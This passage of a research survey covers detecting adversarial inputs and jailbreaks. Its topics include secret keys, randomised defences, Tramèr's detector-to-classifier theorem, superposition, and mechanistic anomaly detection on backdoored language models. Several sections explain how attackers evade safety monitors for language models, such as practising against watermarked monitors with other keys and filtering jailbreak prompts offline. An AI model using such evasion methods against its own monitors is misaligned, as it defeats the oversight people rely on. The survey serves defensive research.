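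Withholding feedback makes it harder for an attacker to learn from failures. Aremu and colleagues assume a monitor that records suspicious responses without telling the user. Their attacker never learns which prompts triggered it, so his attempts don't improve. But such a monitor also blocks nothing, so the attacker receives the harmful text. This may be acceptable when the harm needs many exchanges, such as a spam campaign that the company running the model can stop later. It is much less acceptable when a single answer is dangerous. A refusal would prevent that harm, but it would also tell the attacker that he failed.

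### Kerckhoffs' principle and secret keys

Skeptics of secrecy apply Kerckhoffs' principle mainly to a detector's design. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* cites "open design", a related rule from computer security. But even Carlini and colleagues allow a small, replaceable secret such as a key.

Other researchers use the same principle to defend secrecy, by publishing the method and hiding a key:

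- *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) gives each class a secret code. The network turns an image into a code, and the detector rejects the image if its code matches no class.
- *The Taboo Trap* (2018) puts secret restrictions on a network's activations and rejects inputs that break them. The defender responds to an attack by changing the restrictions.
- *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before classification. The defender can replace the key by retraining the model.

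*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) also relies on a secret key and considers only attackers who don't have it.

Both sides therefore accept that a key may be secret, but they need to establish whether a neural network's key works like a cryptographic one. In a good cipher, a wrong key is useless, so the number of possible keys determines how hard it is to guess the right one. In a detector, an attack built for one key may work against many others, in which case a larger number of keys adds little protection.

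*MagNet* picks autoencoders at random from a pool, assuming that an attacker can neither predict the choice nor fool all of them at once. The original test used attacks built on one autoencoder at a time, with the detectors removed. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) tested an attacker who knew the design but not the parameters, and the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of MNIST images and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that a different attack could beat MagNet without any knowledge of the defence.

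Aremu and colleagues made their keys less alike with activation watermarking. They fine-tuned the language model so that its activations point in a randomly chosen secret direction when it gives a harmful response, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The monitor measures how closely the activations match the secret direction. The defender chooses this direction, whereas an ordinary probe uses one that already exists in the model and that other people can also find. The table gives the share of harmful responses caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

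| Monitor | Unaware attacker | Partly informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, reads text | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 12% | 21% |
| Ordinary probe | 25% | 7% |
| Activation watermarking | 32% | 63% |

The partly informed attacker knew the watermarking method and practised on a monitor with a different key. The real monitor caught between 41 and 76 per cent of the attacker's harmful responses, depending on the pair of keys. This is far more than the ordinary probe caught, but at least 24 per cent still got through, and a wrong key would work much less often against a good cipher.

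The 63 per cent figure is also too favourable to the defender. The same jailbreaking program got past the watermark more often when it ignored the monitor, so an attacker who knew about the watermark could use the ordinary attack and get caught only 32 per cent of the time. The two tests may have counted different sets of prompts, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the tests don't show that watermarking stops most attacks from someone who knows the method.

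In a harder test, the attacker kept only prompts that evaded monitors with four different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 did, and six of those also evaded a monitor with a fifth key that the attacker didn't know. Aremu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 0.6 per cent. But the attacker can discard the other 984 candidates on his own computer, and more than a third of the prompts he submits would work. If attempts were independent, three submissions would give him a 76 per cent chance of success.

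Changing the key requires fine-tuning the model again. The watermark also lowered scores on some mathematics and coding tests by one to two points. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the real monitor.

### Random choices for each input

A defender can avoid a long-lived key by making a new random choice for every input. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and use of random forests and found that it made them more robust in tests on spam and network intrusions.

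Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue against randomising defences. One of them, Carlini, had joined in calling randomisation the most promising direction in 2017. If a random system rejects an input, the attacker can resubmit it and it may be accepted, whereas a system with fixed choices gives the same answer every time. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that voted over randomly altered copies of each image was less robust to resubmission than the same classifier with the alterations fixed in advance.

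They also made three randomised defences deterministic and found that most of their robustness remained. One of them, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67 per cent with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three patterns brought accuracy back to 88 per cent. All three defences were classifiers rather than detectors, and the attacker knew their weights.

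An attacker who can resubmit images would also weaken a defense that chooses randomly among four explanation methods, even if each attack fools only one of them. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds depends on whether the attacker has prepared one image or a different image for each method.

| Defender's choice | Attacker's images | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
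| Random each time | One | 25% | 68% | 94% |
| Fixed and secret | One | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Random each time | Four | 25% | 68% | 94% |
| Fixed and secret | Four | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Lucas and colleagues' argument holds for an attacker who keeps submitting the same image. Against an attacker who has prepared for all four methods, a random choice of method is slightly better than a fixed one. After ten attempts, neither gives much protection, except a fixed choice against an attacker who has only one image.

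## Why robust detection is hard in principle

Secrecy and random choices make it harder for an attacker to find an input that the detector accepts and the model gets wrong. A detector that left no such inputs would not need secrecy or randomness. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone who had such a detector could turn it into a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly. Researchers have made slow progress on building such classifiers. The theorem does not rule out detectors that work only against less informed attackers. Whether these can work depends partly on whether an attack has to cause something abnormal inside the network, and the main accounts of why adversarial inputs exist differ on this.

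### Turning a detector into a classifier

Take a classifier f with a detector d. The pair is robust at an image x up to distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- d accepts x, and f labels it correctly.
- For every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, either d rejects x′ or f labels it correctly.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Tramèr uses this pair to build a new classifier that never rejects. Given an input z, it works as follows:

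1. If d accepts z, return f(z).
2. If d rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that d accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

If the original pair is robust at x up to ε, the new classifier labels every z within ε/2 of x correctly. When d accepts z, the label is right by the second condition. When d rejects z, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and d accepts x. Call the point it finds u. By the triangle inequality,

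D(x, u) ≤ D(x, z) + D(z, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So u is within ε of x and the detector d accepts it, which means the classifier f labels it correctly. If f and d together are robust up to distance ε on 90 per cent of images, the classifier built from them is therefore robust up to ε/2 on at least 90 per cent.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers, a boot is at 0 and ε = 8. The pair labels everything from −1 to 1 "boot" and everything from 9 upwards "shirt", and rejects the numbers in between. If an attacker moves the boot to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, where the only labelled points are "boot". If the attacker moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and could return either label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

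The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is 8 of 255 brightness levels, each number can move by up to half that, 4 levels, in either direction, which gives 9³⁰⁷² or about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Gradient methods might find an accepted point faster, but because d and f are neural networks, no known method is sure to find one in a reasonable time.

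Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. It needs a similar search and also rejects ordinary images close to a decision boundary. If we ignore computing time, the option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance that a defence can withstand.

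### A test for detection claims

Tramèr imagines two announcements about CIFAR-10. In the first, a classifier is right on 90 per cent of images under any change of up to 4 brightness levels. In the second, a classifier with a detector achieves 90 per cent for changes of up to 8 levels. The best classifier at the time was right on about 79 per cent at 4 levels, so experts would doubt the first announcement. By the theorem, they should doubt the second just as much, although it sounds more modest.

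An impossibly slow classifier may be easier to build than a fast one, but Tramèr argues that his construction needs no extra training data, and that data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can already produce networks that resist attack on every CIFAR-10 training image but still fail on new images. He admits that this evidence is not a proof.

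He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. He estimated the robust accuracy each paper implied, generally by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100 per cent. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this gives 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56 per cent. The table also includes detectors by Miller, Roth and Jha and their colleagues, and feature squeezing, which Tao and colleagues had compared with AmI.

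| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied accuracy, with detector | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | 75% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 30% | 55% |

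The last two are the exceptions. Jha and colleagues' detector uses attributions. Its results are modest enough to be plausible, but that doesn't show they would hold against a stronger attack.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which Tramèr treated as estimates of the worst case. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could replace one digit with another, so the detector's good score probably means that the attack was weak.

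The same test applies to ExAD, which had a detection rate of at least 98 per cent in tests that included attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.3. If that budget is on a scale from 0 to 1, and if ExAD did as well against every possible change, its results would imply that there is a classifier that is usually right when each pixel can change by 38 of 255 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right 44 per cent of the time at 13 levels. ExAD's rates are therefore best read as results for the particular attacks tested.

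Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was provably right on 39 per cent of images for changes of up to 4 levels, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent for changes of up to 8 levels. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33 and 32 per cent. All these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so anyone using the test now should compare a detector with current classifiers.

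### What the theorem leaves open

A pair fails Tramèr's definition if a single bad input exists within ε, whether or not anyone could find it. In effect, the attacker knows everything and has unlimited time. A gray-box attacker may not find the bad input, so a detector can fail the definition and still have a high true-positive rate against that attacker. In terms of the secrecy gap, the theorem is relevant to T₂, the rate against fully informed attackers, but does not constrain T₀ or T₁.

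The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates this inequality. The theorem fits jailbreaks even less well, because they have no agreed distance measure and a prompt can have many acceptable answers.

For some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs may be harder than mitigating them, which means still producing a correct output. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that the two are equivalent for classification when attacker and defender both have limited resources. They also constructed a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist. The task is artificial, so the result doesn't show that the same is true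 of real chatbots.

In a later version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. Tramèr's classifier also does its extra computation after the input arrives. The proof concerns generative tasks, but it weakens the general assumption that more computation would not improve robustness.

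### Features that people cannot see

AmI is based on the view of Tao and colleagues that attacks work through features people cannot perceive. If so, an interpretability signal for an adversarial input should show that the answer gets little support from the eyes, nose and mouth, and a lot from everything else.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use imperceptible features on ordinary inputs too, because those features work. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and call any function φ from inputs to numbers a feature. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

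useful: E[y · φ(x)] > 0; robust: E[min_δ y · φ(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a classifier adds up eleven features, one whose average agreement with the right label is 0.8 and ten with 0.3 each, and an attacker can shift every feature by 0.5. On ordinary images the total is 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.8 in favour of the right label. After the attack it is 0.3 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1.7, so the classifier is wrong. The first feature is robust and still supports the right label, but the ten fragile ones now contribute a total of −2, which outweighs its 0.3.

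To test whether fragile features are real patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a boot that the network classified as a shirt was labelled a shirt. To a person, all the labels looked wrong, but a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real members of the new class share. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness.

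This is a problem for a detector that treats inexplicable activity as suspicious, because correct answers rely on fragile features too. A better sign of attack would be a conflict between features, with robust ones supporting "boot" and fragile ones supporting "shirt". The mixed car-and-cat signature that Fidel and colleagues found may show such a conflict. Detecting the conflict requires separating the two kinds of feature, but an ordinary attribution map mixes them. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that forcing a standard network's explanations to look sensible hides features the network relies on, which could remove the evidence a detector needs.

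Other researchers have questioned how neatly features divide into these two kinds:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. An attack could then work through neurons that a person would consider perfectly reasonable.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, networks should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.
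- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks of the last kind exist. For these, there may be no conflict between features to detect.

### Interference between features that share neurons

The third account concerns how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the layer's activations are h = Σ a_i v_i, and reading off feature j gives

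v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore low readings. Suppose "collar" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 other features, and the network ignores readings below 0.5. A picture of a boot that activates three of the 60 at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.3, which has no effect. An attacker who raises all 60 by 0.1 adds 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6 to the reading, which is enough for the network to detect a collar.

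*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this effect in very small networks but left open how much it matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that it may be the main cause of adversarial inputs. They trained 30 small networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons, varying how often the features were active. The number of features stored per neuron correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability (r ≈ 0.99), and adversarial training reduced both.

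They then used sparse autoencoders to count the active features in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, for 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layer | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

On this account, an interpretability signal should show too many features active at once, and for PGD it does. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 22 features for ordinary images in stage 4 and 36 for PGD images. A threshold of 210 active features would be about four standard deviations from either average, so counting features should separate nearly all the PGD images from the ordinary ones. The same count would be almost useless against FGSM, which is easier to detect in the early layers. These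 attackers were unaware of any detector and had no reason to keep the count low.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the shape of the attack as well. In a network with two linear layers, let E be the weights of the first and w_s and w_t the directions that the second uses to read classes s and t. The most efficient change from s to t is

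δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

PGD found nearly the same changes without the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions stopped overlapping and all 1,000 attacks failed. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5 per cent of the time when the data did not determine how features were arranged, and 98 per cent when it forced similar arrangements. An attacker who trains a substitute on similar data may therefore get similar interference, which could explain why hiding a classifier's weights often gives so little protection.

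In image classifiers, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the last layer was compressed to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. A detector would have even less information, because it never sees the original image and so cannot measure what changed. It would have to recognise the altered image's combination of features as unnatural. Stevinson and colleagues do expect attacks to activate features in combinations that natural data does not. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not necessary.

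If superposition were the whole explanation, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They measured each feature's share p_i of total activity in a sparse autoencoder and computed an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four equally active features give F = 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. In small networks, adversarial training raised F by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. Gorton and Lewis had inferred that robust networks have less superposition because autoencoders reconstructed those networks' activations more accurately. Reconstruction accuracy is a different measurement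 from F, so the two results may not conflict directly.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with the one about fragile features. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood for fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, leaving fewer features to share the neurons. At two of the four settings, ordinary training dropped none. However, the weak features were 30 times fainter than the strong ones, so an attack could easily swamp them and the network lost little by dropping them, whereas fragile features in real photographs can be valuable for classification. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary the mechanism is in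 ordinary deep networks.

Tramèr's theorem applies whichever account is right. If one of these signals detected every harmful change of size up to ε without rejecting ordinary images, we could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size up to ε/2. A more realistic goal is a signal that detects the changes attackers can find.

### Whether interpretable networks are more robust

A linear classifier shows why interpretability and robustness might go together. If its score is w · x and the boundary between the classes is at zero, the distance from x to the boundary is

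|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between x and w. The gradient map of this classifier is w itself. An image of length 10 is 0.5 from the boundary if the cosine is 0.05, and 2 if the cosine is 0.2. For images of the same length, the more closely the map resembles the image, the larger the change an attacker needs. The equation doesn't make either property the cause of the other.

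In deep networks, the evidence that robustness makes explanations clearer came first. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that robust networks in general have clearer gradient maps, not just those trained adversarially, although non-linearity weakens the relation. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, adds that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape, as people do.

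Conversely, making networks more interpretable also seems to make them more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have interpretable gradients and found that they became more robust. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports a similar benefit from limiting how far an attack can change a network's explanations. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), another survey, lists more studies of both effects.

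*Interpretable Deep Learning* suggests that robustness and clearer explanations have a common cause, because attacks and gradient explanations both depend on the input gradient. Training that smooths or simplifies this gradient could improve both robustness and gradient explanations without making the network easier to understand in any other sense. Superposition could also explain the link, since a neuron that represents a single feature is easier to interpret and suffers less interference. But this explanation is incomplete, because Bereska and colleagues found that robust networks sometimes represent more features.

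The link is of limited use for detection because these studies mostly measure whether a network still classifies attacked images correctly, not whether its explanations reveal the attacks that succeed.

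## Research directions that have been proposed

Researchers have suggested five ways to make explanations more useful against informed attackers. A defender can train a detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself, flag answers that a model reached in an unusual way, check explanations by intervening on the network, combine detectors that fail on different inputs, or use interpretability to repair the model before releasing it. In the best recent test of the first idea, about half of a fully informed attacker's images evaded detection. The latest experiments on all five did not test an attacker who knows a detector's design but not its parameters, so the case for using them against this attacker rests largely on argument.

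### Training a detector on attacks against itself

Most detectors learn from images built to fool f alone. Their training never includes the images an informed attacker would send, which fool f and also look normal to the detector. The builder can generate such images himself and train on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, did this with a second network, the verifier v, which starts as a copy of the classifier f. They left f unchanged and repeated three steps:

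1. Take an ordinary image with the correct label y and choose a wrong class r.
2. Search for an altered image u, within 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that minimises the quantity below.
3. Train v to give u its correct label, while keeping v's answers on ordinary images close to those of f.

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(v(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong class, and the second falls as v becomes less confident in the right one. G comes from interpretability. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far selected up to 256 activations from f's late layers that best separate real members of the class from successful attacks aimed at it. They call the typical values of these activations the class's signature. G is small when u matches the signature of class r, so the search favours attacks that also produce activations typical of that class.

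If f gives an image the label ŷ, the finished detector computes the score 1 − v_ŷ(x), where v_ŷ(x) is the verifier's probability for the same label, and rejects the image if the score reaches that label's threshold. It doesn't use the signatures. For example, if f labels an altered boot "shirt" and the verifier gives "shirt" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.6 the detector would reject the image.

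The attackers in the test knew everything about both networks. The table gives the share of their successful images that each detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent.

| Dataset | Verifier, limit per pixel | Verifier, ℓ2 limit | Four older kinds of detector, limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | About 100% |

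The results under a per-pixel limit are modest enough to be credible. Tramèr's method gives an estimated robust accuracy of about 30 per cent on CIFAR-10, far below the 79 per cent that the best classifier in his comparison reached at half the distance.

The signatures made the verifier more accurate on ordinary images but did not improve detection. Without G, the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the detector accepted fell from 57 to 51 per cent. Detection depended almost entirely on training the verifier on attacks against it, and without that training the detector accepted 99.8 per cent. The verifier is in effect a second, robust classifier. It labelled only 86 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93 per cent for f, which is a reason to keep f for the actual answers.

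The main objection to this approach is that it tends to overfit to the attack used in training, an objection Liu and colleagues raised about adversarial training in general. The verifier was trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and it missed nearly all the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attack budget may partly explain this. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, but the ℓ2 attack was allowed 3.0. The same change to a full-sized STL-10 image gives 5.2, so the ℓ2 limit was the tighter one there, and the verifier did better.

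If the test attacks were close to the best possible, the verifier would stop at least 43 per cent of a partly informed attacker's images on CIFAR-10 under the same per-pixel limit. Nobody has measured how much more it would stop. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained each detector from three random starts and published their code. An easy first test would therefore be to build images against one version of a detector and try them on another.

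Even without this kind of training, a mathematical guarantee could make it hard for an attacker to pair a wrong answer with a normal explanation. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers such a guarantee for classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of an input's features. Suppose an attacker changes five words of a film review to get a wrong label. The method might guarantee that at least three of them appear among the ten words that the explanation ranks highest, even if the attacker tries to preserve the explanation. This holds whatever the attacker knows. But an ordinary review also has ten highest-ranked words, so a person or a second detector still has to decide which ones look suspicious. The guarantee also applies only when the attacker changes a limited number of features, so it doesn't cover an attack that shifts every pixel slightly.

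### Flagging answers reached in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell whether a model produced an output in its usual way, without anyone having to understand how the model usually works. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will record. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will have tampered with the cameras. Similarly, a classifier may label an image "shirt" because it shows a collar and sleeves, or because an attacker has made tiny changes to it.

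Building the detector requires only a set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally. Since the detector doesn't depend on examples of attacks, it might catch new kinds of attack. If the model always had to use an unusual mechanism to produce a wrong answer, even an attacker who knew the detector's design couldn't avoid triggering one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on two models, each fine-tuned to behave in two ways. Each model answered as well as it could when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and used a faulty rule of thumb when the prompt contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to detect when the model used the faulty rule on hard questions with other names.

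An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes the results from that version as strong, but a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. With more names, detection became much harder on many tasks. The table gives the average AUC over the methods tested.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
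| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Some failures may have simple causes, such as the large difference between the correct answers to the easy and hard questions in the population task. In the sentiment task, though, most detectors did little better than guessing even though the models had clearly learned the two behaviours. None of these tests included an attacker.

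Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without using activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each input varies from copy to copy. For a new input, they calculate the loss against the label the model itself gave. Two inputs that rely on the same mechanism should have losses that rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four copies:

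| Input, labelled "shirt" by the model | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted shirt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New shirt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Altered boot | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The detector averages an input's correlations with the trusted inputs and flags the input if the average is low. For images, the detector can average within each class and use the highest average, since a real image of a shirt should resemble other shirts but need not resemble images from other classes.

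Keenan and colleagues mainly tested their method on backdoors, in which someone has trained the model to misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. On language models, their method had an AUC of at least 0.98 in every test. One model had been trained to hide how the trigger changed its activations. On this model, four detectors that read activations had AUCs of 0.37 to 0.91, and their method had 1.00. But that training targeted detectors that read activations, so this result doesn't show that their method would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

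The evidence on adversarial images is much more limited. Keenan and colleagues ran ordinary, adversarial and other unusual images through one CIFAR-10 classifier and drew a map of the correlations. The adversarial images formed separate groups, but the main experiments include neither a detection rate for them nor an attacker who knew about the method.

The theory behind the method may also fit backdoors better than adversarial images. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary answers intact, so it should depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect those answers. An adversarial image needs no planted mechanism. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that attacks use fragile features that also help classify ordinary images, the model may mislabel an image as a shirt through the same mechanism it uses to recognize real shirts, and the losses could then rise and fall together.

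An attacker with the weights of f could also make his own altered copies and search for an image whose losses follow those of real shirts. He wouldn't have the defender's trusted images, but he could use other pictures of shirts. A similar substitution worked in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

ARC lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its research programme. Keenan and colleagues recommend using their method to supplement detectors that need less computation, because it requires many runs of the model and gradient calculations.

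### Explanations checked by intervention

The attack by Wen and colleagues worked because a probe can detect something that accompanies an answer without causing it. A causal explanation identifies parts of the network that the answer depends on. If the attacker switched those parts off to hide them from the detector, the network should also stop giving that answer.

Researchers usually find causes by changing something inside the network and observing what happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two such interventions. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, and steering adds a feature's direction to the activations. Liu and colleagues similarly describe measuring a component's importance by removing it and recording how much the output changes.

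A detector could remove the features that normally support the predicted label and reject the input if the label doesn't change. Suppose a classifier labels an image "shirt" when its score is above 3. For a real shirt, the collar feature adds 3, the sleeves add 2 and everything else adds 1, so removing the collar and sleeves lowers the score from 6 to 1 and the label changes. For an image of a boot altered to be classified as a shirt, the collar and sleeve features add only 0.5 each, and many faint features add 4 in total. Removing the collar and sleeve features lowers the score only from 5 to 4, so the label stays "shirt" and the detector rejects the image.

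An attacker who knew this design would have to activate the collar feature, which may be possible through interference between features, without putting a collar in the picture. The intervention would then correctly show that the collar feature caused the answer, and the detector would accept the boot. Checking the cause makes a misleading explanation harder to produce only if the feature is hard to activate when the thing it represents is absent.

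The evidence that causal signals work better than activations for detection is still weak. Johnston and colleagues tested some detectors that used estimates of how much the answer would change if each attention head, a component that moves information between words, were replaced by its average. With the same outlier test, these detectors had an average AUC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for detectors that read activations. The estimates came from gradients, so measuring the effects through actual interventions might work better.

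A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two circuits in an image classifier for a picture of a bird, one found by sampling and one proved to remain faithful under small changes to the image. In one layer, the proved circuit contains an extra filter that responds strongly to the area where an attacker had added noise. This suggests that a proof can reveal a component that sampling misses, but the example covers only one picture and does not test detection.

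Causal tests can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the problem that an intervention may push the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. If the label changes after a feature is ablated, the feature may have caused the original answer, or the ablation may have disrupted the network. A detector that confuses the two could reject ordinary images as adversarial.

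An explanation can also pass careful tests and still be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small networks that learned operations from group theory. One team explained the algorithm these networks had learned, a second found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Chatbots are far larger, and if an explanation omits even one route to a wrong answer, an attacker can use that route.

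### Combining detectors that fail differently

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. For two detectors that each miss a share m, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that both miss, if each misses 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% |

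If either of two independent detectors can reject an input, and each has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, together they would reject almost 10 per cent of ordinary inputs.

Several groups recommend combining defenses. Barez and colleagues advise developers to use several independent safeguards of different kinds and to test them against attackers who have full knowledge of them. The UK AI Security Institute's interpretability agenda for The Alignment Project, an international research fund, lists two open questions: whether groups of detectors can detect lies better than a single probe, and whether activation monitoring works better alongside deliberate questioning of the model. ExAD, an early combined detector for images, uses five explanation methods.

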